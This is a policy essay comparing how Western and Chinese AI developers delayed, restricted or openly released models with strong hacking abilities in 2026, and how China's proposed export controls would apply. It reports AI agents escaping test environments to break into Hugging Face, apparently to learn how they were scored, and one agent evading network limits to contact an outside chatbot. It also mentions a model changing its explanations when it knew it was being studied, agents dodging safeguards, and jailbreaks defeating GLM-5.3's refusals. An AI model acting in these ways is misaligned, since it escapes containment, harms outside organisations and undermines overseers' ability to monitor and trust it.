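Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview before any outsider could misuse it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic expected other developers' models to gain this ability soon, so when it announced the model in spring 2026, it gave access only to trusted defenders, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Restricted access has since become a lasting arrangement. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic and OpenAI both require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws.

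The US government imposed a later restriction on Anthropic. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026) reports. Anthropic abruptly suspended access to both. The suspension isn't evidence of how careful Anthropic is, but it does show that withholding a model can put a developer at a commercial disadvantage. Z.ai announced the full release of its open-weight GLM-5.2 shortly afterwards, and its share price soared, according to South China Morning Post's *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*.

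OpenAI mostly held back after something had gone wrong. Its agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident. *Path to Astra* (2026), also from OpenAI, says the company then paused the training that prepares its latest models for release. That pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it had rated "Critical" for cyber risk. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI reserved the full abilities for a small group of testers.

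The second pause went further. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. This is a better rule than a fixed two weeks, although OpenAI itself decides when it is confident.

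OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Reuters relayed on 28 September. This is probably OpenAI's most convincing act of restraint in 2026. It gave up a flagship product because of its own tests, before any customer had the model.

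Anthropic also paused some of its work. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations it had set up wrongly, the earliest in April, as Anadolu Agency reported. By the end of August it had halted cyber evaluations by outsiders and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September it disclosed a fourth incident, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Within days of that call, the company released Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* points out. The releases do not contradict Amodei, because he had asked for a collective slowdown, but they show that the pause on risky training did not stop Anthropic from releasing new models.

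Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown. The delay may well have been costly, but without a published test result or threshold, outsiders cannot confirm that safety was the reason for it.

### Less care, or more capable agents?

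Most of these pauses followed failures. Those failures could mean that Western companies are less careful than they claim, that they have more capable agents, or that the public hears more about their accidents.

A developer with highly capable agents can look reckless next to an equally careful developer with weaker ones. Suppose two developers each run 1,000 tests, and 1 per cent of each developer's tests have a gap in the isolation that should keep the agent inside. The first developer's agents get through a gap half the time, so it can expect five break-ins. The second developer's agents get through once in 50 attempts, so it can expect 0.2 break-ins and will probably have none. If the second developer also discloses only half of its accidents, the expected number that the public hears about falls to 0.1.

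The calculation doesn't excuse the first developer. That developer controls the number of gaps and knows how capable its agents are. To have as few break-ins as the second developer, it would have to cut the gaps from ten to 0.4 per 1,000 tests. A company that builds more capable agents needs better containment, and by that standard both OpenAI and Anthropic fell short. Anthropic's faulty evaluations began three months before it disclosed them, and Hugging Face publicly reported the attack on its systems before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. The September incident is worse for OpenAI in one respect, because the company had two months' warning.

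The developers deserve more credit for disclosure, though not full credit. Hugging Face had already made its break-in public, so OpenAI could have hidden only its own part in the attack. OpenAI not only admitted responsibility but also published a technical report, and METR investigated independently. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scoring them. Alibaba voluntarily disclosed that its ROME agent had mined cryptocurrency, and DeepSeek disclosed that its agents had tried to get around safeguards. Neither company is known to have paused training afterwards, but their incidents were also much less serious.

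### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

The first well-documented Chinese case of restraint came in August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI said that, to the best of their knowledge, no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Concordia AI works with Z.ai on safety, so it is not a neutral judge, but the claim would be easy to refute if wrong.

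Z.ai was also fairly open about the danger. It admitted in its documentation that the model's hacking abilities had grown faster than expected, above all in the later stages of an attack (Cornelißen, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). By Z.ai's own figures, the model scored 54.4 on one test of exploiting flaws, up from 24.4 for the previous model. The company also let vetted security partners evaluate the model during the delay.

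The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, two weeks after the announcement. Z.ai said it had added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training goes with the weights when somebody downloads them, because the screening and monitoring protect only against misuse of Z.ai's own service.

Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, and that none of them worked on safeguarded Claude models. Their claim that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards" is too harsh. Tom's Hardware reports that the unmodified model refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models did, though it refused only 6 per cent of the time once Anthropic's testers had removed its guardrails. Z.ai had evidently trained the model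 to refuse, but released it in a form that let anyone undo the training. Anthropic sells closed models and is preparing to list its shares, so it benefits when people distrust open ones. But the American government's testers at CAISI also rated GLM-5.3's cyber abilities very highly, in a separate assessment published in September.

The two-week delay was probably too short to protect many people. Suppose a defender used the model on the first day to find a flaw in a widely used program. If the program's maker needed three weeks to write a fix and its customers needed another month to install it, the flaw would stay open for more than five weeks after attackers could download the model. Glasswing's partners had roughly four months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Z.ai's release then ended the head start that Anthropic had given up sales to provide,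 because one company's restriction works only until another company, in any country, releases a similar model.

Hardware costs give some protection, because even a compressed version of GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, according to Cornelißen, and few people can run that at home. A criminal group could still rent the machines. Z.ai has also published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, which it first offered anonymously on public platforms as Ox Alpha. Tom's Hardware reports that this version can also attack known flaws at low cost. Developers often test models anonymously to get unbiased opinions, but here it meant that people who noticed something dangerous could not know which company to tell.

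### Moonshot's change of course and DeepSeek's silence

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). If the Concordia AI researcher is right that Z.ai's delay was the first of its kind, Moonshot gave no public safety reason for the 11-day gap. When Kimi K3 got past its limits in a British government test in August, its weights were already public, so Moonshot could at most improve its next model.

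Mint reports that Moonshot began a review after researchers got its Kimi agents to generate instructions for carrying out assassinations and producing biological weapons. A review is a reasonable first step, but it requires little of the company, and it could not change the copies of Kimi that people had already downloaded.

Moonshot took a more substantial step in late October, when it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had deliberately made the model worse at hacking. It said it had removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the simulated tasks on which the model practises, while keeping general coding skills. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 per cent on the company's internal cyber benchmark, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures. The model was still better at hacking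 than its predecessor, and nobody had independently verified the results.

Filtering the training data suits an open-weight developer better than Z.ai's method, because it also protects downloaded copies. A skilled attacker could train the model on the filtered-out data, but that takes more expertise and money than removing refusals.

It is less clear how far Moonshot would go. The company said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If the frontier includes closed models such as Mythos, Moonshot could publish an open model almost as dangerous as Mythos and still keep to its aim. Western frameworks have the same weakness when they measure a model's risk against what competitors have already released. Moonshot planned to publish K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November, so the wait was again less than two weeks. The announcement also came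 a week after Beijing proposed to control exports of AI that finds software flaws, which gave Moonshot a reason to look responsible whatever its views.

DeepSeek does not seem to have publicly delayed or restricted any model on safety grounds. It has published no framework specifying which results should stop a release, and Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro apparently came too late to influence that model's release. DeepSeek may have had less reason to wait than Z.ai. In one of Anthropic's harder hacking tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 succeeded 4 per cent of the time, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 never succeeded. But the test covered only one danger and a smaller DeepSeek model, and it does not show whether DeepSeek would hold back a model that did well on it.

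### Why publishing the weights changes the decision

Closed developers can correct some mistakes that open-weight developers cannot. Suppose a developer finds out a month after release that its model can help with a serious attack. If the model is closed, the developer can withdraw it, and the public has been exposed for one month. If the weights are public and the model stays useful to attackers for two years, the public is exposed for 24 months. An open-weight developer that is as careful as a closed one should therefore test longer before release. Z.ai and Moonshot planned their releases for little more than two weeks after announcement, or sooner, though they may also have tested before the announcement.

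OpenAI's release of its open model, gpt-oss, shows how such a test can work. On 12 July 2025, the day after Moonshot released an earlier open model, Kimi K2, OpenAI postponed gpt-oss indefinitely for more safety tests, according to TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model*. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that OpenAI then retrained the model to carry out malicious tasks, since attackers would do the same, and released it after concluding that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than models already available. Hundreds of versions without safeguards have since appeared. If OpenAI's tests were sound, these versions add little to the danger, because the company had already assumed that users would remove the safeguards.

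Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI's standard keeps changing and that the company set and applied it without outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests. So the best-documented decision about an open model was a Western one, and it delayed OpenAI when a Chinese rival was already on the market. Western open-weight developers in general do not deserve the same credit, because Mistral publishes as little about dangerous capabilities as DeepSeek does.

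Open weights have safety benefits too. CAISI and Anthropic could examine GLM-5.3 without relying on Z.ai for access. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a concentration of power, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026). It would still be dangerous for three companies to control the best AI, even if all three tested their models well.

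How these benefits compare with the risks depends on the kind of danger. A hacking model helps defenders as well as attackers, because defenders can use it to find flaws and repair them. Defenders gain less from a model that helps with biological weapons, because people can't be protected against a new virus as quickly as software can be repaired. Openly releasing a model that is excellent at cybersecurity might therefore do more good than harm after a reasonable delay, but a model that could help a novice obtain a pathogen probably should not be open at all.

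### The Chinese case for openness

Chinese companies have commercial reasons to publish weights. Open release brings attention, investment and talent. It also lets other people run the models on their own machines, which helps a company that cannot buy enough chips to both serve every customer and train its next model. According to Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, open release may also attract business to China's cloud companies. Sharma compares the strategy of giving away the weights and selling services around them to Huawei's strategy in telecommunications.

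The Chinese government's policy is to encourage open-source AI. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, President Xi urged his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" and also called for technological monitoring and emergency response systems, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes an offer to share AI with developing countries, which would also spread Chinese technical standards. It expects that Beijing may introduce "tiered governance", under which the rules for an open model would depend on its risks.

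Kendra Schaefer, a technology policy analyst, told the Trivium China Podcast that China takes AI risk seriously but rejects the idea that its own progress is the problem. After Amodei proposed that companies slow down together, the state newspaper China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit". According to the podcast, about 70 per cent of the derivative models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese ones, so Beijing would lose considerable influence if it restricted Chinese models. Schaefer thinks only a major security incident could change Beijing's mind.

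All this makes it harder for a Chinese company to keep a dangerous model closed. It would lose its main advantage over richer American rivals and go against a policy the president has endorsed. These pressures make Z.ai's two weeks a little more impressive and its decision to publish on schedule less surprising.

### What the October export controls would restrict

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Officials had been discussing the idea with Chinese developers since at least July, according to RANE. As drafted, most of the proposal would not restrict open release.

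| Proposed treatment | What it would cover |
|---|---|
| Export ban | AI that writes malicious code and adapts it to avoid detection; models trained on "core" national data; high-performance agents for defence, government or critical infrastructure |
| Licence | Weights, source code and training methods of the leading models; tools that find software flaws; advanced agents; AI chip designs |
| Simplified procedures, such as an automatic licence | Open-source AI technology; models that a Chinese company runs on its own servers abroad |
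| No control | Use through websites, apps and APIs (connections for other software); technology already in the public domain |

A ministry spokesperson said the planned export controls aimed to prevent misuse against critical infrastructure and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) interprets the controls on leading models mainly as protection for Chinese intellectual property, and those on hacking, training data and minority languages mainly as security measures. The thresholds for leading models support this interpretation. A model would need a licence if it was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten on a recognised measure, which need not reflect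 danger and could simply be how often people use the model.

These are poor measures of danger. When the draft appeared, the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the first threshold, and ChinaTalk counted only four Chinese models that had passed the second, including Kimi K3 but none from Z.ai. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which worried Anthropic and CAISI more than any other open model, would need a licence only if it ranked in a top ten or if officials treated a general-purpose model as a tool for finding flaws. Even then, the draft would not apply to its weights, because they are already public.

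The exemption for public technology may speed up risky releases in the short run. ChinaTalk notes that a company with a model above the thresholds has an incentive to publish it before the rules become final. Moonshot's target date of 4 November for a model of about three trillion parameters fell within that period, though the company may have chosen the date for other reasons.

The exemption for apps and APIs makes more sense from a safety point of view, because a Chinese developer can monitor foreigners who use its model on its own servers and cut off those who do harm. The American order of June 2026, by contrast, stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's models even on Anthropic's own servers.

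The effect on open weights depends largely on how the automatic licences work. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, asks whether they will be little more than extra paperwork or a new way to control open-source AI. An automatic licence would not stop a dangerous release, but officials would know about the release in advance and could later add a test. AI Safety in China headlined its analysis of the controls "not the end of open weight".

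One part of the announcement already applies. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register with the commerce ministry before they transfer any of the listed technologies abroad, for instance by selling the rights or licensing a model's weights to a foreign user. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal stresses that registration is meant to let the government track exports and potential risks, and is not a licence. The form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to publishing weights. The consultation closed on 15 November. Five days later, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) said that the technologies the controls would cover and the activities companies had to register were still unsettled.

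## Whether the gap would last if the followers led

Chinese developers publish fewer tests for dangerous capabilities than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and their safeguards are mostly easier to get around. If they do less because they are behind, the gap should shrink once one of them takes the lead, but it could last if the cause is Chinese politics or what Chinese engineers and officials believe about AI.

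Four explanations for the gap have some evidence. Chinese models may have seemed too weak to need many precautions. Chinese developers may lack money, staff and chips for safety work. The state may direct their attention to other risks. Or the people in charge may worry less about catastrophe. All four could be partly true, but each implies something different about how a Chinese developer would behave if it took the lead.

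### Weaker models, fewer precautions

Suppose two companies have the same policy of restricting any model that can write working cyberattacks. The leader builds such a model in February and the follower builds one in June. In April, only the leader would have restricted a model, so the follower would look careless even though their policies are identical. Comparing the follower's June model with the leader's February model is fairer.

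Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This measures openness rather than nationality, but most of the leading open models are Chinese. On hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a lag of four months on short exercises and seven months on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a more recent figure for hacking, from October, of six to seven months.

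Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, can be compared with American models of roughly equal ability. In AISI's short exercises, it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released on 5 February. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American government's testers at CAISI, also found its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. The table compares GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.3-Codex, using OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) and CAISI's account of what Z.ai reported.

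| At release | GPT-5.3-Codex (February) | GLM-5.2 (June) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's published tests | Included hacking, biology and AI self-improvement | Covered coding and general ability, with no results on hacking, agent security or safeguards |
| Developer's rating of the cyber danger | "High", as a precaution | None known |
| Restrictions | Closed weights, monitoring, and vetting for advanced security work | None on the weights, which anyone could download |

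At about the same level of hacking ability, OpenAI published a warning and restricted its model while Z.ai did neither, so the lag cannot explain the difference.

Z.ai had nevertheless done some safety work that it did not report. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used well-known jailbreaks, and that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. But it never refused in ten exploit-building tasks that stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than the other Chinese models.

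The comparison is a little unfair to Z.ai. GLM-5.2 did much worse than Opus 4.6 on a private software-engineering test run by CAISI, so it may have been a weaker model overall. Customers had also already had access to models that were equally good at hacking for four months, so GLM-5.2 added less danger than GPT-5.3-Codex had. However, OpenAI or Anthropic had monitored how customers used those earlier models, and customers could use GLM-5.2 for the same things without being monitored.

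Z.ai became more cautious as its models improved. Two months later it delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 on safety grounds. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that other Chinese companies have since become more cautious too. In November, Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and Alibaba introduced its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm.

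If precautions follow capability, a Chinese developer that took the lead would soon behave more like OpenAI does now. But a follower can learn from the leader's experience. When Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3, Anthropic had already restricted Mythos Preview and OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face. A leader faces each new danger first and has to look for it before anybody has been hurt. It is not encouraging that Z.ai published no hacking results for GLM-5.2, although OpenAI had shown four months earlier what they might look like.

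The weakness of Chinese models is also becoming a poor excuse for weak precautions. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Ding and Anderson report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that Moonshot's latest model came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one important test, even though Moonshot had removed dangerous cyber data from its training. If weak models have been the main reason for weak precautions, Chinese companies should be publishing proper dangerous-capability tests within a year or so without anyone forcing them.

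### Money, staff and chips

ChinaTalk argues that a lack of money holds back China's AI safety researchers more than ideology does. Chinese graduates who worry about AI can pursue an underfunded doctorate or one of a handful of jobs in the field, but most are expected to find a "real" job eventually. The article puts Western philanthropic spending on AI safety at $250 million to $600 million a year, and says independent work in China receives almost none.

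China's 539 billionaires own about $2.2 trillion, roughly a quarter of what American billionaires own. But Chinese charities received only about $21 billion in 2023, against $557 billion in the United States. The gap is much wider for gifts from individuals, who gave about $4.6 billion in China (22 per cent of the total) and $373 billion in the United States (67 per cent). Individual donors matter here because a wealthy person can support an odd cause for years before any company or ministry sees its value.

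Chinese law discourages this kind of giving. The Charity Law of 2016 requires charities to work under the Communist Party's leadership, and donors mostly choose safe causes such as health and education. Another 2016 law puts foreign nonprofits under the supervision of the public security authorities and requires them to register or find an approved Chinese partner. Many Chinese nonprofits used to get 80 to 90 per cent of their money from abroad and now get about that share at home. ChinaTalk doubts that Beijing would allow large foreign donations for AI safety even if it fully accepted the case for the work.

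Taking the lead in AI would not change these laws. Independent researchers could still struggle to find funding even if their country had the world's best models, and the leading company would have few outsiders to criticise it. State institutes could do some of the work, but they are less likely to pursue an idea that officials dislike or have not yet heard of.

A company that takes the lead attracts customers and investors, so it can afford a bigger safety team. Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, yet by July 2026 investors valued it at about $65 billion, according to CAISI. Chips are harder to get than money. Alvin Graylin and colleagues report that several people Graylin met at the World AI Conference in July blamed American export controls for leaving Chinese developers with too little computing power for safety tests. Those people have an obvious interest in saying so, but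 the complaint is plausible. If a round of tests takes 500 chips for a week, it ties up half the capacity of a company with 1,000 chips, but only 1 per cent of that of a company with 50,000.

Some tests are less expensive, though. AISI estimated that one attempt by GLM-5.2 at its simulated network attack cost about $46 in computing, so ten attempts would cost less than $500. Building the simulated network and hiring people who understand the results would cost far more, but a company can use both again for its next model. A shortage of chips may explain why a Chinese developer publishes a thin assessment, but it is a poor explanation for publishing no hacking results.

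Lack of money is hardly an excuse for the larger companies either, since Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance make large profits from other businesses. More money would make it easier for a Chinese company that took the lead to be careful, but someone at the company would still have to want to spend it on safety.

### What Beijing asks for

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment offers a different reason for the lack of testing. In a May 2026 interview for ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, he said that Chinese companies' tests for frontier risks were nowhere near the American level. He thinks this is partly because they must comply with so many government rules that they do not add voluntary tests. American companies had few such duties and put their effort into voluntary testing. If he is right, Chinese safety staff are occupied with the risks that officials have chosen.

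Sheehan thinks the party follows a pattern with new technologies, which he calls "control, harness, govern". It first makes sure the technology does not threaten its control of information. For AI, this took from about 2021 to 2023 and produced the rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots. It then pushes the technology into the economy, as it is doing with its AI+ campaign. It deals with the wider social effects last, and the new rules on AI companions suggest that this has begun. If the pattern holds, catastrophic risk would be a late priority for Beijing rather than one it always ignores.

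On this explanation, a Chinese developer that took the lead would be about as careful as Beijing wanted, and that could change quickly. Ding and Anderson link the companies' recent cuts to hacking abilities to the export ban the commerce ministry proposed in October. In early November, an official at the state planning commission said China was speeding up new safety standards for developers. The government also has more direct influence over at least one company. Graylin reports that DeepSeek, which began as a private firm, is now partly state-owned and expects long-term state support.

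It is less clear what Beijing would want from a company in the lead. In Tech Policy Press, Graham Webster argues that foreigners paid too much attention to President Xi's July praise of open source. Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable, and China's rules for generative AI require the state to give development and security equal weight. Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance them.

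The China Media Project expects China to put development ahead of safety. In its newsletter, Lingua Sinica, it notes that the government's 2017 AI plan put China's international standing first among the benefits, ahead of security and economic growth. It also argues that provincial officials have often ignored safety rules to meet targets from Beijing. For example, they let factories break environmental rules during the boom of the 1990s and 2000s. More recently, a bicycle-sharing company moved into self-driving cars and announced plans for 70,000 by 2027. Within months, one of its test cars had run over two pedestrians in Hunan.

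These examples are good evidence about local governments, which have thousands of firms to supervise and jobs to protect. They are weaker evidence about frontier AI, because only a few companies can build the most capable models and the central government can watch them closely if it wants to. But if Beijing is hurrying for the sake of national standing, it matters a good deal who is ahead. A government that had reached its goal might relax, or it might start to fear losing the lead, as Washington has. According to the Trivium China Podcast, the Trump administration refused in September to slow AI development, arguing that China was not slowing down.

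The state cannot be the whole explanation, because companies under the same government behave differently. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 two months before the export proposal appeared, while DeepSeek is not known to have delayed any model. Company leaders told Graylin that they had felt no official pressure to stop publishing weights. Beijing has so far left companies a good deal of choice in how they handle catastrophic risk, unlike on Taiwan.

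### What leaders and officials believe

Chan finds that China's political leaders and AI founders do not talk about AI as Sam Altman did in 2015, when he called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In July, Graylin similarly heard Chinese developers describe human-level AI as a system clever enough to do people's work, and loss of control was largely absent from their priorities.

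The Carnegie Endowment's researchers see more convergence. Singer thinks the 2024 Chinese pledge fits a pattern in which China announces its own version of an international idea, in its own political language, before joining the international one. For example, China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI risk, in November 2023. Sheehan asked people involved in TC260's 2025 governance framework what its new passages on misuse and loss of control meant. They told him that the risks were now on the agenda but that they had not yet formed a view on them. The 2026 version covers loss of control in much more detail, which suggests that they have considered it further since then.

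Graylin's fellow contributor Paul Triolo attended the same conference and came away more hopeful. He describes a growing network of laboratories, standards bodies and university institutes that work on frontier risks. One leading safety researcher joked to him that Xi's remarks "could have been written by me". The two accounts are easy to reconcile because Triolo is mainly describing officials and researchers, whereas Graylin is describing the companies, which would be the ones leading.

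Sheehan has also tentatively suggested that Americans worry about terrorists with biological weapons because they feel surrounded by terrorists, while China's leaders mostly fear the United States. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China at the White House under President Biden, disagreed in the same ChinaTalk conversation. He said the party under Xi plans obsessively for the worst case, and attributed its lack of concern to its assumptions about what AI can do. Sheehan's explanation would still hold if China led, but the assumptions Gewirtz described could change as soon as a Chinese model proved them wrong.

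China's response to the calls for a slowdown in September 2026 is weaker evidence than it seems of what its government believes about AI's dangers. After Amodei's proposal, the government rejected a coordinated slowdown, state newspapers attacked his motives, and the minister of state security hinted that American companies were hypocrites. But Washington rejected the proposal too, and a government that took the danger seriously but distrusted its rival might well have responded the same way. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium thinks the dismissive tone hides how much AI regulation Beijing is already planning.

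A simpler reason for refusing is the belief, which Chan reports, that runaway self-improvement is still far off. A Chinese company would find that belief hard to keep if it saw its own models starting to build their successors. American attitudes changed in much the same way. Gewirtz recalls that Vice President Vance and other officials openly mocked AI safety, but that the administration began to take it more seriously after Anthropic briefed it on Mythos.

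The objection to this hopeful view is that believing AI is dangerous does not reliably make developers careful. Altman gave his warning more than ten years ago, yet his company's agents still got out of their test environment twice in one summer. Fear can also make a government secretive. The Trivium podcast draws on China's handling of COVID-19 to suggest that Beijing would not tell others what had happened after a major security incident. Foreign developers would then learn nothing from it.

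Talks between the two governments have produced little that would prevent this. The governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Trump and Xi agreed later that month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to continue the dialogue, with the next meeting due by November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that, before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release.

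Bessent afterwards announced a narrower agreement between the two leaders. It requires that a person always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. It is still worth having, since a mistake by a military system could start a war. But it does not oblige any company to test a model or hold one back, so it is little evidence of how Chinese developers would behave if they led in AI.

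### If Western developers ran short of money

So far the comparison has been with Western companies as they are today, when investors are generous. But the argument began with a scenario in which those companies have lost their funding. Even a Western developer that somehow kept its lead through a crash would be short of cash, so a Chinese successor should be compared with that poorer company.

The Chinese complaint that developers without enough computing power cut corners applies equally to developers in California. A company in trouble would be tempted to sell a model it now restricts, shorten its tests, or move safety researchers to product work. OpenAI reportedly rushed its tests of some models even when money was plentiful.

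Some safety work would probably survive because customers pay for it. OpenAI reported that bad outcomes in one of its tests of agents using computers fell from 18.8 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Any business that wants to give an agent access to its files will want that improvement. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that the model changed its explanations when it recognised that it was being studied. Research on these problems may matter more for keeping control of future systems, but it doesn't attract customers, so a company looking for savings would probably cut it first.

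OpenAI and Anthropic already face competitive pressure. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that the two companies "don't have huge moats" and are vulnerable to cheaper open-weight rivals. He thinks many of their safety concerns are sincere, but sees a conflict of interest when they ask for rules that would hurt those rivals.

Independent Western research depends on the same boom. ChinaTalk's author expects Western giving to AI safety to pass $1 billion in 2027, largely because Anthropic and OpenAI plan to go public, which would make many of their employees rich. If the market crashed first, much of that money would never be donated, and existing donors with technology shares would have less to give. The West would still have looser rules for charities than China, but its researchers could run short of money too.

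The AI Safety Index gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Its three highest scorers, all Western, average 1.58 points more than the three Chinese companies. Suppose a shortage of money lowered each Western company's score by half a point, and the experience of leading raised each Chinese company's by the same amount. The gap would shrink to 0.58, a little over a third of its present size. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the Western scores might barely fall, because safety teams cost little compared with data centres and California's law would still require large developers to publish their frameworks and test reports. Google could also fund its safety work from its advertising business, whatever happened to OpenAI and Anthropic.
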